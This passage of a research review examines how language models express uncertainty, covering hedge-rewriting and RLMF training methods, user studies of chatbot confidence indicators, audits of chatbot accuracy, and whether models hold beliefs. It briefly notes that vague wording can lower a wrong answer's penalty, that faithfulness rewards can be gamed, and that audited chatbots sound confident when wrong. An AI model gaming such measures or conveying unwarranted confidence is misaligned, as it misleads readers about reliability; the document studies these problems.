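### Rewriting with retrieved hedges

Yeh and colleagues represent each phrase by a distribution of the probabilities that readers might infer from it, instead of a single number. Their readers were three language models, which rated sentences containing each hedge. The average rating gives the phrase's strength, and the spread shows how much the readers agree. The spread is needed because "about even" and "possible" may both average 50 per cent, although readers agree much more about the first.

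To rewrite an answer, the method first estimates the model's confidence from its wording, its token probabilities or the agreement among 20 sampled answers. It corrects this estimate using questions whose answers are known. If answers given an estimated confidence of 90 per cent are right only 60 per cent of the time, for example, it lowers the estimate. It then finds the 30 hedges whose averages are closest to that of the corrected estimate, and picks the five whose distributions are most similar to it. If the estimate were tightly concentrated around 50 per cent, the method would favour "about even" over "possible". A language model then rewrites the answer using the five suggested hedges.

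Calibration error fell by 45 to 59 per cent on three sets of questions when the method used agreement among answers as the confidence signal. Faithfulness divergence, which measures how much the truth would surprise a reader, fell by 22 per cent on MMLU's exam questions and by 66 per cent on the other two sets. An editing model that received only the target distribution, without the suggestions, did worse on both measures. The main drawback is that the method has to sample 20 answers to each question.

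The surprise measure penalises a wrong answer less when readers disagree about how confident it sounds. In one comparison, confident-sounding errors scored 2.93 when readers' ratings agreed and 0.49 when they were scattered (lower is better). Vague wording can therefore improve a wrong answer's score, much as analysts, in Kent's view, used vague phrases to escape responsibility.

The method adjusts confidence using known answers, so it aims to match stated confidence to factual accuracy rather than to the model's internal confidence. It could learn to add "possibly" even to wrong answers that the model gives every time.

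### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence as a number, then had another model turn the number into words. Their method, RLMF, rewards a model for stating its confidence faithfully. It is metacognitive because it gives extra weight to answers for which the model also accurately judged its own faithfulness.

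In the first stage of training, the model learns by imitating examples to put a confidence score from 0 to 1 after each sentence. In the second, reinforcement learning, it answers each of 2,000 PopQA questions 32 times. A judge compares the answers, and their agreement gives the sampled confidence in each sentence. The total reward is a weighted sum, shown here for a one-sentence answer with stated confidence c and sampled confidence g, where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

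| What the reward encourages | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 1 − (c − g)² | 12 |
| Factual calibration | 1 − (c − a)² | 1 |
| Correctness | a | 1 |
| Exactly the right format | 1 if met, −1 if not | 3 |
| Few format errors | from 0 down to −1 | 3 |

Suppose the model gives a correct answer in the right format, and its sampled confidence is 0.6. If it states a confidence of 0.9, it earns 12 × (1 − 0.3²) = 10.92 for faithfulness, 0.99 for factual calibration, 1 for correctness and 3 for format, for a total of 15.91. If it states 0.6, the total is 12 + 0.84 + 1 + 3 = 16.84. So the model earns more by stating 0.6 than 0.9, even though the answer is correct.

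Ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question and makes the better answers more likely. RLMF adds a self-judgment. The model sees its answer and predicts, from 0 to 1, how well its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. The actual value is the share of sentences in which the stated and sampled confidence differ by less than 0.10. The self-judgment term is:

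1 − (predicted − actual)²

For example, if three of an answer's four sentences meet this standard, the actual value is 0.75. If the model predicted 0.95, the term is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. RLMF uses the term only when an answer's faithfulness reward is above the average for that question. It then multiplies the excess by one plus the term, so an excess of 0.5 becomes 0.5 × 1.96 = 0.98.

After training, a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, turns the scores into words. It receives each sentence, a list of hedges that suit the sentence's score, and a description of the desired style. It can write for a doctor or a child without retraining the first model. The table shows averages over ten datasets and includes the researchers' own tests of the earlier methods.

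| Model and method | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B Instruct** | 0.60 | 31% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% |
| RLMF, numbers | 0.84 | 41% |
| RLMF, rewritten in words | 0.82 | 41% |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.67 | 38% |
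| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF, numbers | 0.83 | 57% |
| RLMF, rewritten in words | 0.83 | 57% |

(Faithfulness here is a revised score that covers only the range of confidence a model actually shows.)

RLMF produced the most faithful answers from both models without reducing their accuracy. Three larger models given a metacognitive prompt scored lower, with 0.61 for GPT-5, 0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison favours the small models because RLMF had trained them on the property the test measured. RLMF also worked about equally well at every level of confidence on PopQA, which a model could not achieve by always giving the same middling score.

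Liu and colleagues report that RLMF improved on ordinary reinforcement learning by up to 63 per cent. That figure is for Qwen, whose score fell after ordinary training. For Llama, the improvement was 9 per cent. They found that ordinary training often made models write gibberish after an unfinished formatting tag, so RLMF's advantage may come partly from more stable training.

The self-judgment's contribution is also uncertain. Even a poor self-judgment usually increases the weight of an answer with above-average faithfulness. If the model in the example had predicted 0.25 instead of 0.95, the term would still be 0.75, and the excess would count as 0.875 instead of 0.98. Some of the gain may come from giving good answers more weight, regardless of how the model judges them. When the researchers used the plain difference between predicted and actual values instead of its square, Llama scored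 0.77, the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning. Two other formulas gave 0.74 and 0.62.

The choice of training questions also mattered. Before the second stage, the model answered PopQA questions with hedges and rated how well each answer's wording matched its confidence. The researchers then trained it on the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest. When they used random questions instead, Qwen's faithfulness was 0.76 and its accuracy only 23 per cent.

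The paper presents the results on the other nine datasets as evidence that the skill generalises, since reinforcement learning used only PopQA. But the first stage used examples from all ten datasets, each with its sampled confidence. None of these were test questions, but they exposed the model to the typical confidence for each kind of question. This stage alone raised Llama's score from 0.60 to 0.72, half the total gain. Without it, Qwen averaged about 0.69 after RLMF instead of 0.83. The first stage also teaches the answer format, so the drop doesn't measure generalisation alone.

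Training with RLMF takes a lot of compute. Each run used six GPUs, including two for producing and judging answers. Using the trained model takes less compute, because it gives its confidence in a single answer and only the rewriting requires another model.

### Training for correctness instead

Many methods train a model's stated confidence to match whether its answers are right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers and states a confidence q. Its reward is a − (q − a)², where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability p, it earns the highest average reward by stating q = p. The paper reports much better calibration than ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness, with no loss of accuracy.

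RLCR and RLMF can train the same model to state different levels of confidence. Suppose a hypothetical model, Firm, gives the same answer every time a question is sampled, is right 60 per cent of the time and can't tell which answers are wrong. RLCR would train it to state 0.6 every time. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its faithfulness would be only 0.6, because its sampled confidence is 1. RLMF's two calibration rewards together are highest on average when stated confidence c equals (12g + p)/13, where g is sampled confidence and p is accuracy. Firm would therefore state (12 + 0.6)/13, or about 0.97, for its wrong answers as well as its correct ones.

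Faithfulness and calibration conflict less when a model contradicts itself more often on questions it gets wrong, because lower confidence is then both more faithful and better calibrated. In an early RLMF experiment with Llama, the rewards for factual calibration and correctness, if anything, helped faithfulness. Removing the calibration reward slightly lowered faithfulness, from 0.65 to 0.62. Removing the correctness reward instead lowered it to 0.61 and cut accuracy from 39 to 27 per cent.

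In 2025, Liu and colleagues found signs of a stronger conflict when they combined a simple request for hedges with three methods meant to improve factual calibration. One of them, Fact-and-Reflection prompting, makes a model list relevant facts and reflect on them before it answers. It lowered faithfulness from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29 across four models and four datasets. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's probabilities to fit its accuracy, caused no comparable drop. It raised faithfulness in eight of the 16 cases and lowered it in five.

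The third method, SAR, estimates uncertainty by giving more weight to the tokens that matter most to an answer's meaning. It gave scores of 0.10 to 0.17, but these are hard to interpret because SAR may have replaced repeated sampling as the measure of confidence, which could have lowered the scores without any change in the answers' wording.

Reasoning before answering can also make a model's stated confidence better calibrated. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, on six datasets. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. They considered alternatives and revisited earlier steps, which let them adjust their confidence as they reasoned. Calibration got worse when the researchers removed these behaviors from the reasoning.

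This result measures whether stated confidence matches accuracy, so it doesn't show that reasoning makes hedges more faithful. In Gani and colleagues' study of reasoning models, the wording of the reasoning was almost unrelated to sampling consistency. RLMF's tests turned reasoning off wherever possible, so they don't show whether reasoning helps either.

### A learned signal or a learned style

RLMF's reward and its test both define internal confidence as agreement among sampled answers. A high score shows that a model has learned to predict this agreement from a single answer, which is an achievement because the model can't see the other answers. But the model may not be using an internal signal of uncertainty. It might instead have learned to give low numbers for questions about obscure films and high numbers for questions about school science. Ackerman's experiments suggest that visible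 signs of difficulty can predict a model's behaviour about as well as its own uncertainty does.

The hedges produced by Faithful Uncertainty Tuning vary between answers to the same question, so they aren't based only on the topic. The trained OLMo model used "certain" or "very likely" when it answered that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*, but "almost impossible" when it answered "Hartman Genus". However, "Hartman Genus" is a strange enough name that a model might hedge on it without using any internal signal.

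In RLMF, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite turned the numbers into hedges, so the method's success doesn't show that the trained model has learned what "probably" means. Gemini also rated how decisive the hedges sounded, and it may agree with its own usage more than human readers would. Human raters compared the hedges with those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning on variety, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability, and RLMF's won at least 95 per cent of the comparisons. But the raters weren't asked what probability each hedge conveyed, so the evaluation doesn't show whether people read the hedges as Gemini does.

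A more direct test would change a trained model's internal confidence while keeping the question and answer the same. Kumaran and colleagues used a similar method to study confidence ratings, copying in activations from a low-confidence question. If this swap made a trained model add "probably" to an answer it had stated flatly, the hedge would depend on the internal signal. If the wording stayed the same, the model would more likely have learned which questions usually call for a hedge.

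## How readers respond to chatbots' hedges, and how chatbots hedge in use

A faithful hedge helps only if it changes what a reader believes or does. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Should I Trust This?* through interviews, a survey and an experiment, all with chatbot users in the United States. They looked at "factuality indicators", cues that help people judge whether an answer is true, such as a confidence label, a percentage or a list of sources. Most of the researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

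### What people take "confidence" to mean

The eight people interviewed, aged 16 to 29, looked at mock-ups of a chatbot conversation about a medicine's side effects. They all wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during their interview.

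These meanings call for different responses. Suppose an answer makes 20 statements about a medicine and is labelled "85 per cent". If that is the chance that the whole answer is right, all 20 statements are probably true. If it is the share of statements that are right, three are wrong and the reader should look for them. If it is the share that came from the source, the other three may still be true. A reader who thinks the chatbot has already checked the answer won't look for errors at all. Faithfulness scores usually measure something else, how often the chatbot would give the same answer again, so even a perfectly faithful 85 per cent could mislead most of these readers.

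In the survey of 1,000 adults, 79 per cent thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 59 per cent for everyday matters such as recipes and 42 per cent for role-playing and games. Only 14 of the 1,000 said they always checked the answers. Yet asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom of the ways people checked, below searching online and looking at the chatbot's sources, so the hedges that matter in practice are the ones a chatbot gives unprompted.

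### An experiment with 5,151 people

Each participant in the experiment spent at least 30 seconds studying one screenshot of a question and a chatbot's answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some participants saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answer about labetalol was dangerous because it gave the starting dose as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

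The researchers also varied the indicator. One group saw none, and another saw only icons for sources. The other four groups saw a sign of high or low confidence:

- a small text label
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85 or 30
- source icons and a sentence in the answer itself, such as a warning that few sources gave the same plant-care instructions

The last of these comes closest to an ordinary hedge, although it refers to the sources and not to the chatbot's own doubt.

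People rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Answers with a high-confidence indicator averaged 3.77, and those with a low-confidence one averaged 3.62. If people had converted confidence levels of 85 and 30 per cent directly to that scale, the ratings would have differed by 2.2 points rather than 0.15. This comparison is rough because the scale didn't ask for a probability and only one of the four formats used numbers. But the gap between high and low confidence didn't differ significantly between formats, so people seem to have given all of these signals little weight. They also weren't good at judging the answers themselves, rating correct ones only about 0.15 points higher than wrong ones.

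The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right and asked again about trust and overall impressions. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Difference between | Trust, before | Trust, after | Impression, before | Impression, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and wrong answers | 0.08 | 1.94 | 0.12 | 2.40 |
| Indicators (largest significant gap) | 0.16 | none | 0.20 | none |

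Suppose we pick one person at random from each of two groups. With a d of 0.16, the person from the more trusting group would give the higher rating about 54 per cent of the time, hardly more often than chance. With a d of 1.94, they would do so about 91 per cent of the time.

The loss of the indicators' effect is unsurprising, since someone who knows that an answer is wrong doesn't need an estimate of whether it is wrong. It would be more informative to know whether people would rely on the chatbot's next hedge, but the experiment couldn't test this because each person saw only one conversation.

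The comparison between indicators is also weak evidence about which one is most useful. Small labels produced more initial trust than percentages, but a good indicator should lower trust in wrong answers rather than raise trust overall. No indicator could have done that reliably in this experiment, because the researchers attached high and low confidence to both correct and wrong answers. The results show how strongly people react to a confidence signal, but not how much a faithful one would help them.

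Warren and colleagues argue that people judge confident mistakes especially harshly. Interviewees said they could accept low confidence in a right answer, but one said that high confidence in a wrong answer would probably make them give up on AI. The experiment supports this idea only weakly. After the reveal, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. But seeing high confidence had first raised people's trust, so it had more room to fall and may have ended up about the same as the other group's.

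The paper also suggests that confidence indicators work less well for medical questions. People trusted the medical answers least, both before and after the reveal. But high confidence raised the perceived accuracy of answers on all three topics, and the differences in the size of the increase were not statistically significant.

### Wording that follows the model's confidence

An earlier set of experiments comes closer to testing faithful hedges, because the researchers took the model's confidence in each answer from its token probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions, each with a model's explanation of its answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The participants never saw the model's confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice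 exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

The researchers measured two gaps between the model and its readers. The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well the readers' confidence does. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well the readers' confidence does. Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident in half of its answers and 50 per cent confident in the other half, and is right exactly that often, so its overall accuracy is 70 per cent. If readers rate every answer at 85 per cent, they overestimate its accuracy by 15 points. They also can't tell the more accurate half from the less accurate half, so their discrimination is 0.5, while the model's is about 0.74.

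Real readers who saw the models' default explanations generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers. The models' own confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the readers' judgments did.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models rewrite their explanations at three lengths and three levels of confidence, with the confidence wording at the start. Firmer wording made people more confident, but so did longer explanations, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. A measure of decisiveness based only on hedges would miss this effect of length. Readers could be surer of a long answer than a short one even if both said "probably".

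Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's confidence, with hesitant explanations for the answers it was least sure of. This is the best evidence so far that faithful hedges would help readers, though the study's design favoured that result. The researchers picked questions so that the model's confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high. Faithful hedges would be much less useful from a model that is nearly certain of most of its answers, including many wrong ones. The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to judge the exam questions, so they had to rely on the wording, while a doctor reading about a drug might pay it less attention.

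### From belief to action

A reader may notice a hedge and still follow the answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional search engine that used a language model. When its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. The effect depended heavily on the hedge's wording, as Warren and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

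Less agreement with a chatbot is an improvement only if people reject its right answers less often than its wrong ones. Warren and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers. Some of these mistaken rejections are unavoidable. If a chatbot hedges 30 answers and 12 are wrong, a reader who ignores all 30 avoids 12 mistakes but loses 18 correct answers. A reader who looks up all 30 loses only time, so hedges are more useful to people who can check the answers.

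Whether people should act on a hedged answer also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In a series of experiments by Zhou and colleagues, each with 25 people, players gained a point for relying on a right answer from an assistant called Marvin and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. If an answer has a probability p of being right, relying on it gains 2p − 1 points on average. Assuming that players score nothing when they don't rely on Marvin, they should rely on any answer for which p is above one half. So a hedge that lowers a player's estimate from 90 to 60 per cent shouldn't change the player's choice, although it should certainly stop someone from taking a dose of labetalol. Counting how often people rely on hedged answers may therefore underestimate how well they understood the hedges.

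General warnings seem to affect readers less than hedges on particular answers. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues had 508 people read a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. The readers' existing attitudes mattered more. People may have been right to ignore the disclaimer, since a notice that applies equally to every answer doesn't help them decide which ones to doubt.

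### How chatbots word their answers in use

In all of these experiments, researchers wrote the hedges or told a model to produce them. Audits of commercial chatbots record what people actually get, and several describe answers that sound confident whether or not they are good.

BMJ Future Health (2026) reports on an audit of 250 answers about health from five chatbots. The auditors judged 30 per cent of the answers somewhat problematic and 20 per cent highly problematic. The chatbots consistently sounded confident, added few caveats, and declined to answer only twice.

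The quality of the answers varied much more than their tone. According to AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026), 32 per cent of answers to open-ended questions were highly problematic, compared with 7 per cent for closed questions. Chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where about a quarter of answers were still problematic, and did badly on nutrition and athletic performance. A chatbot that hedged its nutrition advice more than its vaccine advice would have given people a useful warning. (The headline goes too far, because an answer can be "somewhat problematic" without being wrong.)

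This is strong evidence that the wording was a poor guide to accuracy, but not that it was unfaithful. Like the invented model Firm, a chatbot might give the same mistaken nutrition advice every time. But online sources conflict about nutrition, so it is at least as plausible that the answers would have changed on another run. The auditors would have needed to ask each question many times to find out.

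Audits of chatbots' answers about news and politics have the same limitation. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained a factual error. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that in many cases the chatbots' confidence made biased or inaccurate answers more misleading. The audit's 90 per cent failure rate on elections also counts bias and poor choice of sources, which hedging wouldn't fix.

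Refusals are easier to count than hedges. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audits how often chatbots repeat false claims. The Decoder reports that by August 2025 every major chatbot NewsGuard tested answered every prompt, so people who asked about a false story no longer got a refusal, the clearest signal that a chatbot didn't know. Some chatbots repeated false claims in 40 per cent of cases or more, while Claude did so in 10 per cent. These models are now old, and a chatbot can still hedge when it answers.

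The need for hedges may also differ between languages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a two-week audit in February 2026 that tested six chatbots on the same day's BBC news. Average accuracy was between 88.9 and 91.3 per cent for five of the six regional news services but only 79.3 per cent for Hindi. The questions were multiple-choice, so the scores don't show how the chatbots would have worded their answers. If they sounded equally sure in every language, Hindi speakers would overestimate their accuracy the most.

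### Answers that change from day to day

Some audits repeat their questions, which brings them closer to measuring internal confidence. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT judged whether scientific claims were true. It did about 60 per cent better than random guessing, which is roughly 80 per cent accuracy if guessing gets half the claims right. Mesut Cicek, who led the study, was equally concerned that ChatGPT gave different answers when asked the same question again.

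The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has a permanent benchmark that includes asking chatbots the same questions repeatedly. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how its staff questioned leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For the first report, they annotated by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. They assessed factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty, and consistency includes whether it gives materially the same answer over time.

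Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive subjects. Chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, and in one of these a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Chatbots also repeatedly gave outdated information, sometimes presenting an old policy or figure as current.

A chatbot that answers a question wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday may not have been uncertain on either day. The company may have updated the model, or a web search may have found a better page. Asking the question twenty times within an hour would mostly rule out these explanations. Asking once a day instead shows how much the answer depends on when someone asks, which matters to the public but isn't the same as internal confidence. Full Fact could still get a rough measure of faithfulness from its own records by checking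 whether chatbots expressed more uncertainty on the questions where their answers changed.

The Open Data Institute also found that language models' answers to questions about British public services were highly inconsistent. Its director of research, Elena Simperl, said that using the models safely would mean "being open about uncertainty". Openness may not be enough, however. According to the institute's research, reported in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, people tend to follow bad advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or think the system knows better.

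Some of the caveats that Full Fact found missing concern where a rule applies, rather than how likely an answer is to be correct. Several chatbots gave a single answer to questions on which the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Adding "probably" to such an answer would make it sound more careful, but it wouldn't tell a reader in Scotland that the rule applies only in England.

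## What honest expression of uncertainty requires

In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues want models to answer and report how unsure they are, even when they can't tell which of their answers are true. They argue that a model that answered only when it was sure, and so never needed to hedge, would withhold too many correct answers. They also redefine "hallucination", the usual word for a model's made-up facts, as a confident error rather than any error, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge counts as a hypothesis for the reader to check.

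### The cost of silence

The main example is a simulation of 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. Each answer has a confidence score. Right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap so much that discrimination is only 0.71. Yona and colleagues adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so that poor calibration couldn't explain the result. They then had the model withhold every answer that scored below a cut-off, and tried different cut-offs.

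For every 100 questions, the model starts with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. A cut-off high enough to leave only 5 wrong answers also removes 39 of the right ones, or 52 per cent. The model then gives 41 answers, 36 of them right, and leaves the other 59 questions unanswered. The 5 wrong answers are 5 per cent of all the questions, but about one in eight of the answers the model still gives. Judging by the paper's score distributions, getting that second share down to 5 per cent would mean discarding well over 90 per cent of the correct answers.

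The same trade-off appears in real models. Yona and colleagues plotted results from SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most leading models declined few questions and made many errors, while the models that declined more often gave fewer correct answers. They think models have improved mainly by learning more facts rather than by getting better at recognising what they don't know. They also cite an experiment that trained models to confess to deliberate rule-breaking. The models didn't also learn to admit making up facts, perhaps because they had no internal sign that those facts were false.

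Hedging preserves correct answers that would be lost if a model declined to answer whenever it was unsure. Suppose a model is 60 per cent confident in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. If it adds "probably" to each answer, readers get the 60 correct answers and know that any of the 100 could be wrong. But this example assumes that the model is calibrated. If only 20 of the answers were right, "probably" would reflect the model's confidence just as faithfully, but it would present 80 wrong answers as likely to be true.

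### Whether an internal target is easier to hit

Yona and colleagues argue that faithfulness is more achievable than truthfulness because a model only has to detect its own confidence, say 0.6, and choose words that match it. Training with metacognitive feedback supports this, since Llama 3.1 8B then scored above 0.8 on faithfulness while still getting most of its answers wrong.

But a model may not easily detect a fact about itself. Sampling consistency depends on twenty answers the model hasn't written, so a model that writes "probably" has to predict what they would be. The token probabilities give nearly all of that information for a one-word answer, but not for an answer that follows pages of reasoning, because different runs may reason differently.

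Training also changes the uncertainty that a model's hedges should express. As a result, developers need examples to teach a model how to hedge, but the right hedge depends on what the model knows at that moment. Yona and colleagues call this the "bootstrapping paradox." An example that says "I don't know" about a fact the model has learned will teach it to express doubt it doesn't have. Post-training may also remove some of the uncertainty that developers want the model to express.

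Faithfulness is also easier to game than factual accuracy, because training can change how often a model contradicts itself about who wrote *The Dress*, but not who wrote it. Developers who reward faithfulness should therefore check, as Eikema and colleagues did, that the answers haven't become more repetitive.

### Objections

Many users prefer firm answers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. Yona and colleagues answer the complaint about clutter by saying that faithful hedging isn't meant for creative work, and that in a long answer the model can flag a single date or line of code as uncertain. Their reply doesn't cover training, where a faithful model will lose comparisons if the raters reward certainty. Still, the OpenAI update suggests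 that users dislike misplaced certainty as well as needless caveats, and most people in Warren and colleagues' survey wanted to know when a chatbot was unsure about health.

Better probes might separate true answers from false ones, so that models could withhold false answers while losing far fewer true ones. Yona and colleagues doubt this, because it would require models to represent truth in the same way across countless obscure facts. They would rather use the confidence signals that models already have. That is sensible for now, but if a working probe showed that an answer the model gives every time is probably false, almost any reader would want a hedge, even though faithfulness would not require one. Matching hedges to sampling consistency is therefore a fallback for when no better signal is available.

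Yona and colleagues argue that work on hedging complements efforts to make models more accurate rather than distracting developers from them, since only more knowledge can fix "honest mistakes", where the model is confident and wrong. However, under the new definition of hallucination, a developer could report fewer hallucinations by adding hedges without correcting any errors. Publishing the overall error rate beside the rate of confident errors would prevent this.

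Yona and colleagues argue that a model with search tools still needs to detect its own uncertainty, because it has to decide when to search and how far to trust the results. Otherwise it will look up facts it already knows, or fail to look up ones it doesn't. This is convincing, and it also means that a hedge isn't always the best response to doubt. For example, a model that is 70 per cent confident about a drug dose should look it up if it can.

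### Whether a model has beliefs to report

Honesty normally means saying what you believe, so it matters whether a model believes anything. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who call a model "75 per cent confident" generally mean literally that it has that degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence. These researchers often say they want honest models, and they recognise that a model could produce well-calibrated numbers just by imitating a careful person.

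Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. They take a credence to be a real state that helps cause what someone does. Probes can predict from a model's activations, better than chance, whether a statement is true. But probes could also do this if the model had something like desires that happened to be stronger for true statements. Even a belief-like state might only mark statements as true or false, without degrees of confidence.

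The evidence has improved since 2024. Kumaran and colleagues altered the assessment that Gemma had stored after an answer, and this changed Gemma's confidence rating. A credence should affect reported confidence in this way.

Even if credences exist, repeated sampling may not measure them. The results depend on temperature and on top-p, a common setting that limits sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. If a model gives "Alex" a probability of 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, only "Alex" remains, and all twenty answers will begin with it. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 and no threshold, because these settings reproduce the probabilities the model learned in training. Even with these settings, they see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should equal the model's degree of belief in it.

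Human behaviour gives some reason to doubt that variation across a model's repeated answers measures its uncertainty. Someone who is 60 per cent sure that van Warmerdam wrote *The Dress* would name him every time if asked twenty times for a best guess. The variation may come earlier, among the candidate answers that cross the person's mind, as in the theory that Steyvers and Peters describe. But nobody has shown that a model's samples play the same role as those candidates.

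Token probabilities don't directly give a model's credence in a proposition. Keeling and Street imagine asking a model "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and finding a probability of 0.70 on "Yes" and 0.12 on "probably". Adding the two would treat a hedge as a full yes, and leaving out "probably" would ignore a relevant answer. They find no principled way to turn these numbers into one credence. Rewording the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can also change the probabilities, although the proposition is the same.

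Economists often infer credences from choices instead. Keeling and Street note that researchers don't usually measure models' credences this way, though they could use bets to do it. But when Ghosh and colleagues deducted points for wrong answers, models often skipped questions for which they also stated a confidence of 90 or more, so their choices and statements don't indicate a single credence.

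We therefore don't yet have grounds to call sampling consistency a belief. It measures what the model is disposed to say if asked again, and a hedge can report that disposition accurately or inaccurately. A fuel gauge that reads "full" when the tank is half empty isn't lying, but its manufacturer is responsible for fixing it. Until there is better evidence that chatbots have beliefs, a developer is likewise responsible for its chatbot's misleading hedges.

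### Whose meaning counts

Yona and colleagues use "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" to mean that it might well give a conflicting one. But most readers would take "probably 1912" as a claim about the date, not about the model's next answer.

The faithfulness formula compares how likely the reader thinks a claim is to be true with the model's confidence, measured by the consistency of its answers. A good match helps the reader only if claims with a confidence of 0.7 are true about 70 per cent of the time. So readers need a model that is at least roughly calibrated, even though the definition of faithfulness doesn't require calibration.

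A model's hedges should be judged by what readers take them to mean. Readers would struggle to learn the model's own meanings, which Liu and Cohan found shift from subject to subject, and it is easier to retrain one model than to teach all its users what its hedges mean. ODNI takes the same view in its directive, which includes clear communication as part of accuracy.

Readers disagree about what a given hedge means. Printing a number beside the hedge helps, as Wintle and colleagues showed, but a chatbot should also say what the number measures. "About 70 per cent likely to be true" and "I would give this answer about 14 times in 20" are different claims, and a model may be able to support only the second.

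### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the version of 29 October 2026, which is organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being "truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". Another, "faithfulness to human intent", means serving what people want and does not concern hedges.

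Being truthful about uncertainty is close to faithfulness because it concerns the model's own state. Whether a model is truthful about what it knows also depends on the outside world, since nobody can know something false. If a model is sure of a wrong dose and says it knows the dose, it conveys its certainty correctly but misreports its knowledge. The summary therefore seems to cover faithfulness and part of the purpose of calibration, but it doesn't settle which should take priority when they conflict.

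OpenAI had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec in August 2026, according to its release notes. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October version with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Guidance on hedging needs difficult examples, such as a question the model always answers the same way on a subject where it is often wrong.

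OpenAI has also measured how often its models follow the Spec. Overall compliance was 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures combine many kinds of behaviour, so they are weak evidence about hedges.

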